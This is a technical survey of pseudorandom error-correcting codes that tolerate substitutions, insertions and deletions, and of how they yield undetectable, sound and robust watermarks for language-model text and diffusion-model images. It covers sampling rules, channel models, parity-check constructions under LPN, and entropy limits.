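# Pseudorandom codes that survive insertions and deletions, and their use in watermarking generated text and images

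## Watermarks, codes and kinds of error

A watermark in generated text or images is a hidden signal that lets the holder of a key recognise a model's output. Much recent theory of such watermarks is based on pseudorandom codes, which are error-correcting codes whose codewords look random to anyone without the key. Christ and Gunn (2024) introduced the idea and built the first examples in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*. Their codes tolerate substituted symbols and random deletions. Ordinary editing does more damage, because people cut sentences, add words and paste in their own passages, and each inserted or deleted symbol shifts every symbol after it. Codes that survive such edits are hard to build, and harder still when their codewords must look random.

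### Randomness as a place for a signal

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the tokens so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special token that ends the response. If "quick" has probability 0.6 and "fast" has probability 0.4, a random number determines which is chosen, and either word is a valid output of the model.

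Latent diffusion models, a common type of image generator, use their randomness mostly at the start. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) describes them as beginning with a long list of normally distributed numbers, the starting noise. A neural network guided by the prompt removes the noise step by step, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. The same prompt with different starting noise gives a different picture.

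A provider can put the watermark into these random choices without altering the finished work. The generator receives a string that looks random instead of truly random numbers, and a detector with the key recovers an approximation of that string from the text or picture. For pictures, Gunn and colleagues run the denoising in reverse and read the signs, plus or minus, of the recovered noise. For text, the tokens themselves serve as the approximation, because the sampling rule ties each token to a symbol of the string. The older practice of altering a finished picture cannot produce an undetectable mark without extra assumptions, because anyone who has the original can compare the two.

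A watermark needs some randomness to replace. If a prompt allows only one answer, any watermark would change that answer and so be noticeable. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, therefore promise detection only for responses with enough *empirical entropy*, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model would give exactly that response. A response with a probability of one in a thousand has about ten bits. Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues (2024), in *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes*, put typical language models at only about one bit of entropy per word.

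### Three demands, and why two are easy

Christ and colleagues gave the first formal account of undetectable watermarks, and later work added a serious tolerance for alterations. Three demands result.

- *Undetectability*: no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original, however often it queries them and whatever prompts it tries.
- *Soundness*: the detector almost never flags a text that somebody chose without the key.
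- *Robustness*: the detector still succeeds after every alteration in a stated class.

Any two of these are easy to achieve without the third. One example is a model whose only job is to print 200 coin flips as zeros and ones.

Suppose first that soundness is not required. The provider could then leave the model unchanged and use a detector that flags everything as watermarked. Nobody could notice or remove this watermark, but it would be useless because the detector could not distinguish the model's output from other content.

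If the watermark doesn't have to be undetectable, the provider can pick one secret string of 200 coin flips and output it in answer to every request. The detector flags any text that agrees with this string in at least 150 places. An unrelated string agrees in about 100 places, and 150 is seven standard deviations above that. An editor who only replaces symbols has to change more than 50 of them to escape detection. But a user can notice the watermark by making two requests, since both return the same string.

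A third scheme gives up robustness. The model draws the first 100 flips at random and computes the other 100 from them with a keyed pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The detector repeats the computation and checks that the result matches the second half. An unrelated text passes with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and a user would need about 2⁵⁰ responses before seeing the same first half twice. But changing a single flip in the first half makes the detector compute an entirely different second half, so it no longer detects the watermark.

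The first response from the scheme with one secret string, taken alone, is exactly as random as the original model's. Golowich and Moitra (2025), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, use this scheme to show that *distortion-freeness*, a weaker property that concerns one response at a time, guarantees little. An earlier published scheme with that property starts from a random point in a long stored key. With a key of a million symbols, it can produce at most a million different texts, and a repeat becomes likely after about a thousand requests.

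It is debatable whether a watermark needs full undetectability. Christ and Gunn concede that some noticeable changes might be acceptable if the output stays good. They still argue for undetectability because nobody can measure quality in every use of a model, and an undetectable watermark causes no visible loss under any measure that a computer can evaluate efficiently. The case for soundness is more obvious, since detectors that rely on stylistic clues have already led to false accusations against students. Christ and colleagues cite evidence that non-native writers of English are falsely accused more often.

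Robustness must have a limit, because a person with an equally good model of their own can write an unmarked text. Golowich and Moitra consider weaker opponents, such as an editor who wants to improve an article or a student with an essay due in an hour. The 2023 scheme is undetectable and sound, but it is not robust even against them, because its detector needs a sufficiently long stretch of unchanged text.

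### From ordinary codes to pseudorandom ones

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. The simplest example is the repetition code, which writes every bit three times and so turns 010 into 000111000. If the string arrives as 010111000, the receiver takes the majority bit in each block of three and recovers 010. The *rate* of a code is the number of message symbols per codeword symbol, here one third.

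The redundancy is easy to detect. A random string of nine bits falls into three uniform blocks only once in 64 cases, and longer random strings show the pattern even more rarely. Encryption alone does not solve this. Alrabiah and colleagues give the example of Alice, who can encrypt her message and then apply an error-correcting code if she wants to hide only its content. If she also wants to hide that she is sending a message, this method fails because the code's structure is detectable. Applying the code first and then encrypting does not help either, because standard encryption with random-looking output has, as Christ and Gunn observe, essentially no robustness to errors.

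A pseudorandom code has to do both jobs at once. It consists of three algorithms:

- **KeyGen** takes a security parameter λ, a number that sets how hard the scheme should be to break, and outputs a secret key sk and, in the public-key version, a public key pk.
- **Encode** takes the encoding key and a message m of k symbols, and outputs a codeword of n symbols from an alphabet Σ. It makes random choices, so the same message gives a fresh codeword each time.
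- **Decode** takes the secret key and any string, and outputs either a message or ⊥, which stands for "no codeword here".

Christ and Gunn's definition requires these algorithms to meet three conditions. Below, negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/λᶜ for every constant c, and E is the *channel*, meaning whatever alters the codeword between encoding and decoding.

*Robustness to E.* For every message m,
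Pr[Decode(sk, E(Encode(pk, m))) = m] ≥ 1 − negl(λ).

*Soundness.* For every fixed string c,
Pr[Decode(sk, c) = ⊥] ≥ 1 − negl(λ).

*Pseudorandomness.* Let U be a source that answers every query with a fresh, uniformly random string of n symbols. For every polynomial-time algorithm A that holds pk and may send queries,
|Pr[A outputs 1 when Encode answers] − Pr[A outputs 1 when U answers]| ≤ negl(λ).

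For a secret-key code, Encode uses sk instead of pk, and A receives no key. In the soundness condition, "fixed" means that the string is chosen before the random key. The condition therefore protects an author who writes without any knowledge of the key from a false alarm, but it gives no protection against somebody who uses the public key to produce codewords on purpose. Robustness is defined only with respect to a particular channel, and much of the difference between the known codes is in which channels they tolerate.

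If k = 0, there is only one possible message and the code is *zero-bit*. The decoder can detect only whether a codeword is present, which is enough to tell whether a text carries the watermark. A *multi-bit* code has k ≥ 1, so it has at least two possible messages. Gunn and colleagues suggest using these messages to carry timestamps, user identities or digital signatures.

A *secret-key* code needs the secret key for both encoding and decoding. With a *public-key* code, anyone can encode but only the holder of the secret key can decode, and the codewords must look random even to people who have the encoding key. "Public" here means that anyone can plant the watermark, not that anyone can check for it. Christ and Gunn treat schemes that let anyone check a text for the watermark, but only the provider plant it, as a separate problem.

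Every sufficiently robust pseudorandom code gives a watermark, and every undetectable, sound and robust watermark for text gives a pseudorandom code. To show the second direction, Alrabiah and colleagues imagine asking a language model for a random sequence of the words "apple" and "orange". If the model carries such a watermark, its answers look like random strings, and the detector recognises them even after damage and rejects unrelated strings. The model with that prompt is therefore the encoder of a zero-bit pseudorandom code, and the detector is the decoder.

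### Two ways to count errors

The *Hamming distance* between two strings of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. The *edit distance* is the smallest number of edits that turns one string into the other, where an edit is the insertion, deletion or substitution of one symbol. Compare

10101010
01010101

The strings differ in all eight positions, so their Hamming distance is 8, the largest possible. Their edit distance is only 2, because deleting the first 1 from one string and then appending a 1 produces the other. With a thousand symbols in the same alternating pattern, the Hamming distance would be 1,000 and the edit distance would still be 2.

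Not all papers count edits the same way. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows only insertions and deletions, so a substitution counts as two operations. The distance between x and y is then |x| + |y| − 2·LCS(x, y), where LCS(x, y) is the length of the longest string that can be obtained from both by deleting symbols. For the pair above, the LCS is 7 and the distance is 8 + 8 − 14 = 2. The two conventions differ by at most a factor of two, but the difference matters when comparing exact percentages between papers.

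Since a deletion followed by an insertion can imitate any substitution, correcting insertions and deletions is at least as hard as correcting substitutions. The greater difficulty is the loss of *synchronisation*, the knowledge of which received symbol belongs to which position of the original. *Synchronization Strings over the Optimal Alphabet* (2026) describes how one insertion or deletion shifts the positions of all later symbols. *Synchronization Strings and Codes for Insertions and Deletions* (Haeupler and Shahrasbi, 2021) quotes a 1963 expert panel that called synchronisation "a fundamental communication problem", and traces the first codes for it to Vladimir Levenshtein's work of 1966. Only in the late 1990s did Leonard Schulman and David Zuckerman develop efficient codes for a constant fraction of such errors.

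"A constant fraction" means that the number of edits may grow in proportion to the length n. At 5 per cent, a text of 10,000 symbols may undergo 500 edits, and a text of a million symbols may undergo 50,000. Some codes are guaranteed to survive fewer edits, such as √n, which is 100 for the shorter text and 1,000 for the longer. Golowich and Moitra consider a constant fraction the right target for text because replacing one word in twenty with a synonym takes little effort, and even a well-meaning editor makes changes at a steady rate.

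How an everyday change to a text is classified depends on how the text is split into tokens. Swapping a word for a synonym is a substitution if both words are single tokens; if the new word takes up two, there is also an insertion. Cropping a text deletes symbols, and adding a sentence inserts them. Paraphrasing mixes all these kinds of edit. Edits can also happen unintentionally, because when software turns tokens into readable text and later splits that text into tokens again, the new sequence may differ from the original.

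One well-known trick uses only deletions. A user asks the model to put an emoji between each pair of adjacent words, then deletes the emojis. The model used symbols of the hidden string to choose the emojis, so deleting them removes about half of the string's symbols, spread evenly over its length.

Image watermarks mostly avoid this difficulty. A latent diffusion model starts from a fixed-length list of noise values, and the detector maps any picture back to a list of the same length. Changes to the picture may alter many entries but, as Alrabiah and colleagues note, do not add or remove any.

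### What the channel has to go on

Two channels that make the same number of errors can do very different amounts of harm, depending on the information used to choose the errors.

| Channel | Information behind the errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None; chance decides symbol by symbol | Each token vanishes with probability 10% |
| Oblivious | None, though the pattern may be as awkward as possible | A program that trims the opening of every text |
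| Efficient, with access to the codeword or public key | The text itself, perhaps other watermarked texts or the encoding key | A user who studies many responses before editing one |
| Unbounded, with the secret key | Everything, and unlimited computing time | An attacker who has obtained the detection key |

For the same type and number of errors, a code proven to survive one of these channels also survives the weaker ones above it. An impossibility proof for one channel extends only to stronger channels, so codes against oblivious channels may still exist even if no code can withstand a channel that uses the public key.

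Random errors come in two standard forms. The binary symmetric channel flips each bit independently with some probability p, and the binary deletion channel removes each bit independently with some probability q. An oblivious channel, the kind Huang and colleagues assume throughout, may apply any pattern of errors up to a set limit, as long as the pattern does not depend on the keys or the codeword. Taken strictly, this condition excludes an editor who reads the text before changing it.

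The third row of the table covers several models. Dehmel and Li (2026), in *A Public-Key-Dependent Adversarial-Deletion Ceiling for Fixed-Alphabet Multi-Bit Pseudorandom Codes*, distinguish a *key-independent* channel, which may depend on the codeword but not on the public key, from a *public-key-dependent* one, which may depend on both. In both cases the codeword is fresh, and the attacker does not choose it. Alrabiah and colleagues study a stronger, *adaptive* attacker, who in the public-key setting holds the encoding key and may choose the randomness used to generate the codeword. They also consider attackers who can submit strings to the detector and see its answers.

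An example from Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach shows how much weaker oblivious robustness is than adaptive robustness. A watermarked model is modified to give an unmarked answer whenever the prompt itself carries the watermark, and to answer normally otherwise. Oblivious attackers cannot exploit this exception because they have no watermarked text to use as a prompt. An adaptive attacker can request a watermarked response, then submit it as a prompt and get unmarked text without editing anything.

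*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) considers the strongest attacker, who knows the secret key and has unlimited computing power. Such an attacker can tell codewords from random strings, but robustness is still possible because it requires only that the decoder succeed after any permitted number of edits. The paper calls this *strongly adaptive* robustness. Christ, Golowich and colleagues want this property so that a provider could give the detection key to anyone who wishes to verify a text, without making them better able to remove the watermark within the permitted number of edits.

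## How a hidden codeword steers what a model generates

To carry a watermark, a model needs a sampling rule that lets the codeword influence the text without changing what the model is likely to write. Christ and Gunn give such a rule for a simplified model that writes one bit at a time instead of one token. At each step the model computes the probability p that the next bit is 1, and an ordinary sampler outputs 1 with exactly that probability. The watermarked sampler also reads the next codeword bit x and outputs 1 with probability

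p − (−1)^x · min(p, 1 − p).

When x is 1, the formula adds min(p, 1 − p) to p, and when x is 0, it subtracts the same amount. If p = 0.3, the sampler outputs 1 with probability 0.6 when x = 1 and never when x = 0. If p = 0.8, it always outputs 1 when x = 1 and outputs 1 with probability 0.6 when x = 0. At p = 0.5, it copies the codeword. At p = 0 or p = 1, the codeword has no influence because the model's output is already certain.

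### Why users cannot notice the codeword

If x were a fair coin flip, the amount added in one case would cancel the amount subtracted in the other, so the sampler would output 1 with probability p on average. With p = 0.3, for example, the average of 0.6 and 0 is 0.3. This holds at every step, whatever bits came before, so a string of independent coin flips would give each complete response the same probability it has under the original model.

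No efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish codewords from coin flips. Christ and Gunn derive undetectability from this by contradiction. If an efficient test could distinguish the watermarked model from the original, anyone could use it to break the code. Given strings from a source that produces either codewords or coin flips, they would run the model themselves, feed the strings into the sampling rule and pass the responses to the test. Coin flips produce exactly the original model's responses, and codewords produce watermarked ones. The test would therefore identify the source as reliably as it identifies the watermark, which contradicts pseudorandomness. The argument covers any prompts and any polynomial number of queries because the sampler uses a fresh codeword for each response.

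### Errors before anyone edits the text

Because the rule leaves p unchanged, the output follows the codeword only partly. At p = 0.3, a codeword bit of 0 always produces a 0, but a codeword bit of 1 produces a 0 with probability 0.4. Codeword bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the output disagrees with the codeword 20 per cent of the time. At p = 0.05, a codeword bit of 1 produces a 0 90 per cent of the time, and the overall disagreement is 45 per cent. In general, the disagreement rate is 1/2 − min(p, 1 − p).

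No other rule for a single bit achieves less disagreement without distorting the model. To avoid distortion, the two output probabilities, one for each value of x, must average to p, and disagreement falls only as they move apart. Christ and Gunn's rule already puts them as far apart as probabilities between 0 and 1 allow.

The model itself therefore acts as a noisy channel, which Christ and Gunn call the *embedding channel*. Any later editing adds more noise. If the embedding gets 20 per cent of the bits wrong and an editor then flips 10 per cent at random, the final error rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26 per cent. If the embedding gets 45 per cent wrong, the same editing raises the error rate to 46 per cent.

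In real text p changes from bit to bit, so a general guarantee has to use entropy. Christ and Gunn prove that, except with negligible probability, a long stretch of output whose empirical entropy averages more than α bits per symbol disagrees with the codeword in at most a fraction 1/2 − α²/16 of its positions.

Most of the signal comes from surprising bits. If the model gave the bit it actually produced a probability of q, that bit matches the codeword with probability

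1/2 + 1/2 · min(1, 1/q − 1).

For q ≤ 1/2 this probability equals 1, because the sampler outputs the less likely bit only when the codeword has the same bit. For q = 0.95 it is about 53 per cent, barely better than chance. An event with a probability of one in a million contributes about 20 bits of entropy, but a bit supplies only one match however surprising it is. The proof therefore counts at most one bit of entropy per symbol and shows that the average under this cap is at least α²/2. The square in the lemma comes from this step.

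The bound is conservative. If p is 0.05 throughout, α is about 0.29 and the lemma's upper limit on disagreement is 49.5 per cent, while the true rate is 45 per cent. Even that rate is too high for a code that corrects errors in up to a quarter of its symbols, so such a code would fail before anyone edits the text. An unrelated string disagrees with the codeword about half the time, so the detector has to detect a difference of only five percentage points. Even if it knew the exact codeword, it would need 1,600 bits for that difference to reach four standard deviations.

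For this reason Christ and Gunn require a code that survives any fraction of substitutions below one half. Such a code also tolerates some editing. If the embedding errors stay below 1/2 − ε and an editor flips bits at random with probability 1/2 − δ, the combined error rate is at most 1/2 − 2εδ, which is still below one half, so a suitable code can handle it.

### Long responses and excerpts

A codeword has a fixed length n, and a response may be much longer, so the sampler takes a new codeword after every n bits. The model's probabilities in the second block depend on the text of the first, which depends on a codeword made with the key. The embedding errors in the second block may therefore depend on the key, but the code's guarantee covers only errors that do not. The first version of Christ and Gunn's proof overlooked this dependence. In the corrected version, they add a random mask to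 each codeword, flipping the bits where the mask has a 1. Each block has its own mask, which is part of the secret key.

A block can begin anywhere in an excerpt, and deletions can change its length, so the detector tries every start and end point with every mask. It reports a watermark if any attempt decodes. The number of attempts grows polynomially and each has a negligible chance of a false alarm, so the overall chance of a false alarm is also negligible.

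An excerpt must contain at least one complete block with enough entropy. For a code that tolerates error rates up to 1/2 − ε, the theorem requires an excerpt of L bits to have at least 4√ε · L + 2√2 · n bits of empirical entropy. The second term allows for the incomplete blocks at the two ends, which the proof does not use.

### From tokens to bits

Language models choose among many thousands of tokens, so the binary rule has to be adapted. One method assigns each token a string of bits, with no string being the beginning of another. Suppose the next token is "quick", "fast", "swift" or "rapid", with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, and the strings are 0, 10, 110 and 111. The first bit is then 1 with probability 0.5. If it is 1, the second is 1 with probability 0.5, and if that is also 1, the third is 1 with probability 0.4. Multiplying the three gives 0.1, the probability of "rapid".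 Sampling the bits one at a time therefore reproduces the original distribution over tokens, and the watermark can act on each bit.

The translation preserves the total entropy but spreads it over more symbols. With binary strings of equal length, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs 17 bits per token. If a token has one bit of entropy, each binary symbol has only about 0.06 bits on average, and the lemma guarantees only that disagreement is at most 49.98 per cent. A Huffman code reduces this effect by giving frequent tokens shorter strings.

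Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, object that random bit flips poorly describe how people edit text. Replacing a token changes a run of bits at once, so the errors come in clusters. If the old and new tokens have bit strings of different lengths, the replacement can also change the number of bits and shift all the later ones. The detector then loses synchronisation, even though no word has been added or removed.

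Christ and Gunn acknowledge that clustered errors make their random-error model unrealistic here, and they suggest using only one bit per token. That bit can be the first in the token's string or one assigned to the token at random. Replacing a token then changes at most one bit, and deleting a token removes exactly one.

This leaves some of the entropy unused. Suppose a model writes "quick" with probability 0.6 and "fast" with probability 0.4. If the two words have different bits, the output disagrees with the codeword 10 per cent of the time. If they have the same bit, the codeword cannot influence the choice, and the output disagrees 50 per cent of the time. Assigning the bits at random gives an average of 30 per cent. Using the first bit of a Huffman code can lower this rate, but only if the word frequencies used to build the code resemble those of the text, which Mazor and colleagues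 consider a strong assumption.

### Why the alphabet has to be small

A code may use more than two symbols, and a larger alphabet makes insertions and deletions easier to handle, but ordinary text seldom has enough entropy to carry such symbols. Steering a token reliably towards one of |Σ| symbols takes roughly log₂|Σ| bits of entropy. Alrabiah and colleagues estimate one bit per word, which is equivalent to a choice between two equally likely words. If each word is randomly assigned a bit, at least one of the two has the required bit three times out of four. If each is instead assigned one of 1,024 symbols, the chance of a match falls to about 1 in 500.

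Golowich and Moitra's code for edits has an alphabet that grows with the security parameter, so the entropy it needs per token grows too. Christ, Golowich and colleagues call this unrealistic and conclude that text needs an alphabet of constant size, ideally binary. Alrabiah and colleagues point out a problem with treating several words as one unit to get more entropy. Ten words at one bit each have enough entropy for 1,024 symbols, but changing one word in every ten could then corrupt every symbol of the codeword.

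Low entropy also limits what any watermark can survive. Mazor and colleagues consider an answer of 2L words, each "zero" or "one" with equal probability. An editor who changes at most L words can turn it into any of at least half of all possible answers. If the detector still flagged all of these, it would flag at least half of all random answers and violate soundness. So no sound watermark at one bit per token can survive an adversary who may replace half the tokens.

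### A watermark for one bit of entropy per token

Mazor and colleagues ask whether a watermark can survive substantial editing when most tokens have little entropy and the vocabulary is large. Their scheme gives every token a secret random bit and uses a binary pseudorandom code. For each position in the text, the sampler draws two candidate tokens independently from the model's distribution. If their bits differ, it keeps the candidate whose bit matches the codeword's bit at that position. Otherwise it keeps either with equal probability.

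This procedure also leaves the model's output distribution unchanged when the codeword bits are uniformly random. Let D be the probability the model assigns to a particular token. Both candidates are that token with probability D². Exactly one candidate is that token with probability 2D(1 − D), and the sampler then keeps it half the time. The sampler therefore outputs the token with probability D² + D(1 − D) = D. As before, the watermark is undetectable because the codewords are pseudorandom.

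For tokens with at least one bit of empirical entropy, the two candidates differ at least half the time, and two different tokens have different bits half the time. The sampler can therefore choose a token that matches the codeword bit in at least a quarter of cases. In the rest, the token's bit matches by chance half the time, so the expected disagreement is at most 37.5 per cent. This rule is somewhat weaker than Christ and Gunn's, since disagreement in the example with "quick" and "fast" averages 38 per cent instead of 30. But it needs only two draws from the model and no calculation of how much probability falls on each bit.

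Christ and Gunn had already mentioned assigning random bits to tokens. Mazor and colleagues contribute a proof that starts from the entropy of whole tokens and does not depend on the size of the vocabulary. Repeated words complicate the proof, because an unlucky assignment of bits does damage each time the model chooses among the same words. A new assignment for every token would avoid this, but a single insertion or deletion would then make the detector use the wrong assignment for every later token. Mazor and colleagues therefore change the assignment only once per codeword. If a fraction δ of a block's tokens have at least one bit of entropy, then with probability at least 1/4 over the assignment, the disagreement in that block is at most 1/2 − δ/16.

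A long text has many blocks, so some of them will almost certainly have a good assignment. The main theorem therefore covers stretches at least n codewords long, where n is the security parameter. With n = 128 and codewords of 1,000 tokens, the minimum is 128,000 tokens, the length of a novel. The theorem does not guarantee detection in shorter texts, though it may well be possible.

The paper has four results, all for texts in which a constant fraction of the tokens have at least one bit of entropy.

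| Alterations survived | Further conditions on the text | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Random substitution of any fraction of tokens below one half | A sufficiently long stretch | Hardness of LPN |
| The same, plus random deletion of any fraction below one | A sufficiently long stretch, written in answer to a "natural" prompt | Hardness of LPN |
| The same substitutions and deletions | A sufficiently long stretch | A stronger binary code, which nobody has yet built |
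| A small constant fraction of arbitrary insertions and deletions | A stretch that makes up a constant fraction of the maximum output length | The permuted codes conjecture |

LPN, or learning parity with noise, is the problem of distinguishing noisy linear equations over bits from random ones. The first two results assume that it is hard even for algorithms that run for 2^O(√n) steps. "Random substitution" here includes more than flipping bits. The editor may prepare a list of replacements for every token in advance, such as synonyms, but the tokens to replace are chosen at random. This model of editing does not cover an editor who reads the text and picks the most damaging places to change.

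The second result assumes that the prompt is "natural", meaning that every token of the answer has the same probability of disagreeing with the codeword, independently of the others. Christ and Gunn need a similar assumption for deletions, because the code they use there is guaranteed to work only against random errors. The condition can fail under the emoji trick, where the predictable emojis carry no signal but the words between them do. Mazor and colleagues concede that the condition is "overly restrictive to the point of being rather unrealistic", since words in ordinary language depend on one another and vary in entropy. The third result would remove the condition, given a binary code that survives both adversarial substitutions and a large fraction of random deletions.

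Only the fourth result covers edits chosen by an adversary. It uses the binary code of Christ, Golowich and colleagues, whose security depends on the conjecture that noisy codewords look random after a secret rearrangement of their positions and symbols. The fraction of edits it tolerates is small and, ignoring logarithmic factors, shrinks with the fourth power of δ. If the share of tokens with a bit of entropy falls from a half to a tenth, the tolerated fraction becomes about 625 times smaller. The unpredictable tokens must also be spread over a large part of the output, because an adversary could otherwise concentrate the edits on the one passage that carries the watermark.

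### Why a robust watermark already contains a code

The conversion also works in the other direction, as the example with "apple" and "orange" showed. A watermarking method that works for every model must also work for a program that prints fair coin flips, so this direction does not depend on how well a real language model imitates coin flips.

Alrabiah and colleagues extend the correspondence to what an attacker knows. An attacker who has seen many watermarked responses corresponds to a channel with access to many codewords, and an attacker who can query the detector corresponds to a channel with query access to the decoder. A proof that no pseudorandom code survives a given channel therefore rules out a general method for making undetectable watermarks that survive it.

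Building a watermark for ordinary text requires a code that corrects embedding errors as well as edits. In the other direction, the code obtained from the coin-flip program is guaranteed to correct only edits, because the program has p = 1/2 at every step and can copy a codeword without errors.

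## Codes proved to survive substitutions

Because sampling already corrupts many bits, a watermark for text needs a binary code that tolerates a constant fraction of errors, ideally any fraction below one half. *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (Ghentiyala and Guruswami, 2024) builds codes for any error rate that shrinks towards zero as codewords get longer, assuming only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Codes for constant error rates have required much stronger assumptions.

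A simple scheme from Christ and Gunn shows why it is hard to make a code both pseudorandom and robust to errors. The encoder draws ℓ random bits and computes each later bit from the ℓ bits before it, using a keyed pseudorandom function. The decoder repeats the computation and counts the matches. One wrong bit spoils up to ℓ + 1 comparisons, so the scheme survives only error rates well below 1/ℓ. A smaller ℓ tolerates more errors, but then two codewords will share the same opening ℓ bits after about 2^(ℓ/2) codewords, and the same bit will follow in both. With ℓ = 10, a user could notice this repetition after only about 32 codewords.

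### Planting secret parity checks

Christ and Gunn's main construction replaces the keyed function with simple parity and keeps secret which positions it applies to. A *parity check* is a set of positions, and a string satisfies the check if it has an even number of 1s in those positions. XOR, written ⊕, adds bits without carrying, so 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The code works as follows:

1. The key generator draws r secret checks, each a random set of t out of n positions, with t proportional to log n.
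2. It draws g random n-bit strings that satisfy all r checks. These are the columns of the *generator matrix* G.
3. It draws a random n-bit mask z.
4. The encoder XORs a random selection of the columns together, XORs the result with z, and flips each bit with a small probability.
5. The decoder XORs the received string with z and counts the checks that hold. If noticeably more than half hold, it reports a codeword.

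The XOR of two strings that satisfy a check also satisfies it, so every combination of G's columns satisfies all r checks before noise is added. If a check covers positions 2, 5 and 7, flipping bit 5 breaks it and also flipping bit 7 repairs it. The secret key contains the checks and the mask, and the public key contains G and the mask. A provider who wants a secret-key code can also keep G private.

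Without the noise, anyone could distinguish codewords from random strings by XORing pairs of them to cancel the mask. The results from slightly more than g pairs would be linearly dependent, which is very unlikely for random strings when g is much smaller than n. The LPN assumption is that noisy combinations of the columns of a random matrix look random even to somebody who has the matrix. Under this assumption, G doesn't help the decoder recognise codewords, so it needs the planted checks.

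### Counting the checks that hold

Suppose each bit is wrong independently with probability η. Give a correct bit the value +1 and a wrong bit the value −1, so that each bit has an average value of 1 − 2η. A check holds if an even number of its bits are wrong, which is when the product of their values is +1. For independent bits the averages multiply, so the product of t values averages (1 − 2η)^t. If the check holds with probability P, the same average is P − (1 − P) = 2P − 1. Therefore

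P = 1/2 + (1 − 2η)^t / 2.

Here η is the combined error rate from the encoder's own noise, the sampling and any editing.

For t = 10 and η = 0.1, b = (1 − 2η)^t is about 0.107, and a noisy codeword satisfies each check with probability 55.4 per cent. At η = 0.2 the probability is only 50.3 per cent. An unrelated string satisfies about half of the r checks, with a standard deviation of √r/2. A noisy codeword satisfies rb/2 more checks on average, which is b√r standard deviations. When r = 64/b², a threshold halfway between the two averages is four standard deviations from each, and the false alarm rate is about one in 30,000.

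| Error rate η | Chance that a check holds (t = 10) | Checks for a margin of four standard deviations | Checks for Christ and Gunn's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.4% | 5,600 | 120,000 |
| 20% | 50.3% | 1.75 million | 12 billion |
| 26% | 50.03% | 150 million | 90 trillion |

The last column is larger because Christ and Gunn want the false alarm rate to become negligible as the code grows. Their decoder accepts only if the fraction of failed checks is below 1/2 − r^(−1/4), so b/2 has to exceed r^(−1/4). The proofs allow r to be at most 0.99n, so a codeword must be longer than the number of checks. The 26 per cent row matches the earlier example, in which sampling got 20 per cent of the bits wrong and an editor then flipped 10 per cent. At that error rate, ten-position checks would need a codeword of about 150 million bits even with the smaller margin.

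Checks on fewer positions are much less sensitive to noise. At an error rate of 26 per cent, about 5,200 checks on three positions are enough for the same four-standard-deviation margin. But a codeword of about 5,300 bits has only about 25 billion sets of three positions, and an attacker with G could test them all on one computer. With ten positions and 5,600 bits, there are about 8 × 10³⁰ sets. Some attacks are faster than trying every set, and they matter for choosing real parameters.

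Dense checks, by contrast, make decoding impractical. If a check covers 500 of 1,000 positions and 10 per cent of the bits are wrong, the bias b is about 10⁻⁴⁸, and the decoder would need more than 10⁹⁸ checks. Christ and Gunn let t, the number of positions in each check, grow like log n. The bias then shrinks only polynomially in n, so fewer than n checks suffice if the constant in front of the logarithm is small enough. The number of possible checks still grows faster than any polynomial.

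### Making chosen errors behave like random ones

The calculation assumed random errors, but an editor might change one passage heavily and leave the rest alone. For the basic code this makes almost no difference, because each check uses random positions. If a fixed pattern changes 20 per cent of the bits, each position in a random check has about a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, wherever the changes are. The positions within a check are all different, so the errors are not perfectly independent, but Christ and Gunn show that this lowers b by at most 2t²/n. For t = 10 and 1.75 million bits, that is about 0.0001, compared with a bias of 0.006.

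This argument fails if the errors depend on the checks, which could happen if the codeword revealed information about them. The mask z prevents this because it is uniformly random, which makes a single masked codeword a uniformly random string independent of the checks. An editor who does not know z can choose the errors after seeing every bit of that codeword, and they will still be independent of the checks.

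The mask is also necessary for soundness. The all-zero string satisfies every parity check, so without a mask the decoder would flag it under every key. With the mask, the decoder tests a uniformly random string regardless of the submitted text, so about half of the checks fail.

Codes made of several blocks also need a secret permutation of their bits. Suppose a codeword has ten blocks of 5,600 bits, and an editor may change 10 per cent of its bits. Randomising one block changes only about 5 per cent of the codeword, but the decoder can no longer read that block. If the encoder shuffles all 56,000 bits with a secret permutation and the decoder undoes it, the same changes spread across all the blocks. The probability that a given block has errors in more than 10 per cent of its bits is then at most e⁻²⁸, less than one in a trillion.

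Ghentiyala and Guruswami generalize this step. They start from any scheme whose decoder accepts noisy codewords more often than random strings, by a margin of at least one over a polynomial. The new encoder joins many codewords, gives each its own mask and permutes all the bits together. The new decoder reverses these steps and counts how many blocks the old decoder accepts. This makes the chances of rejecting a noisy codeword and of accepting a random string both negligible, while preserving pseudorandomness. Reversing the masks and the permutation requires every bit to stay in its position, so they do not help against insertions and deletions.

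### A protected seed for longer messages

The code so far is zero-bit. To send k bits, Christ and Gunn encode each bit as a separate block, using a codeword of the zero-bit code for a 1 and a random string for a 0. They add one more codeword at the end, because otherwise the all-zeros message would be encoded as a random string. A secret permutation then protects the blocks from concentrated errors. The rate is very low because each message bit takes up a whole block.

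They raise the rate by using this low-rate method only for a short random seed, which a pseudorandom generator expands into a long, random-looking string. The encoder applies an ordinary error-correcting code to the message and XORs the result with the long string. It then adds the protected seed, permutes all the bits and sends them. The decoder recovers the seed, regenerates the long string, removes it and uses the ordinary code to correct the remaining errors. Anyone who does not know the seed cannot see the structure of the ordinary code.

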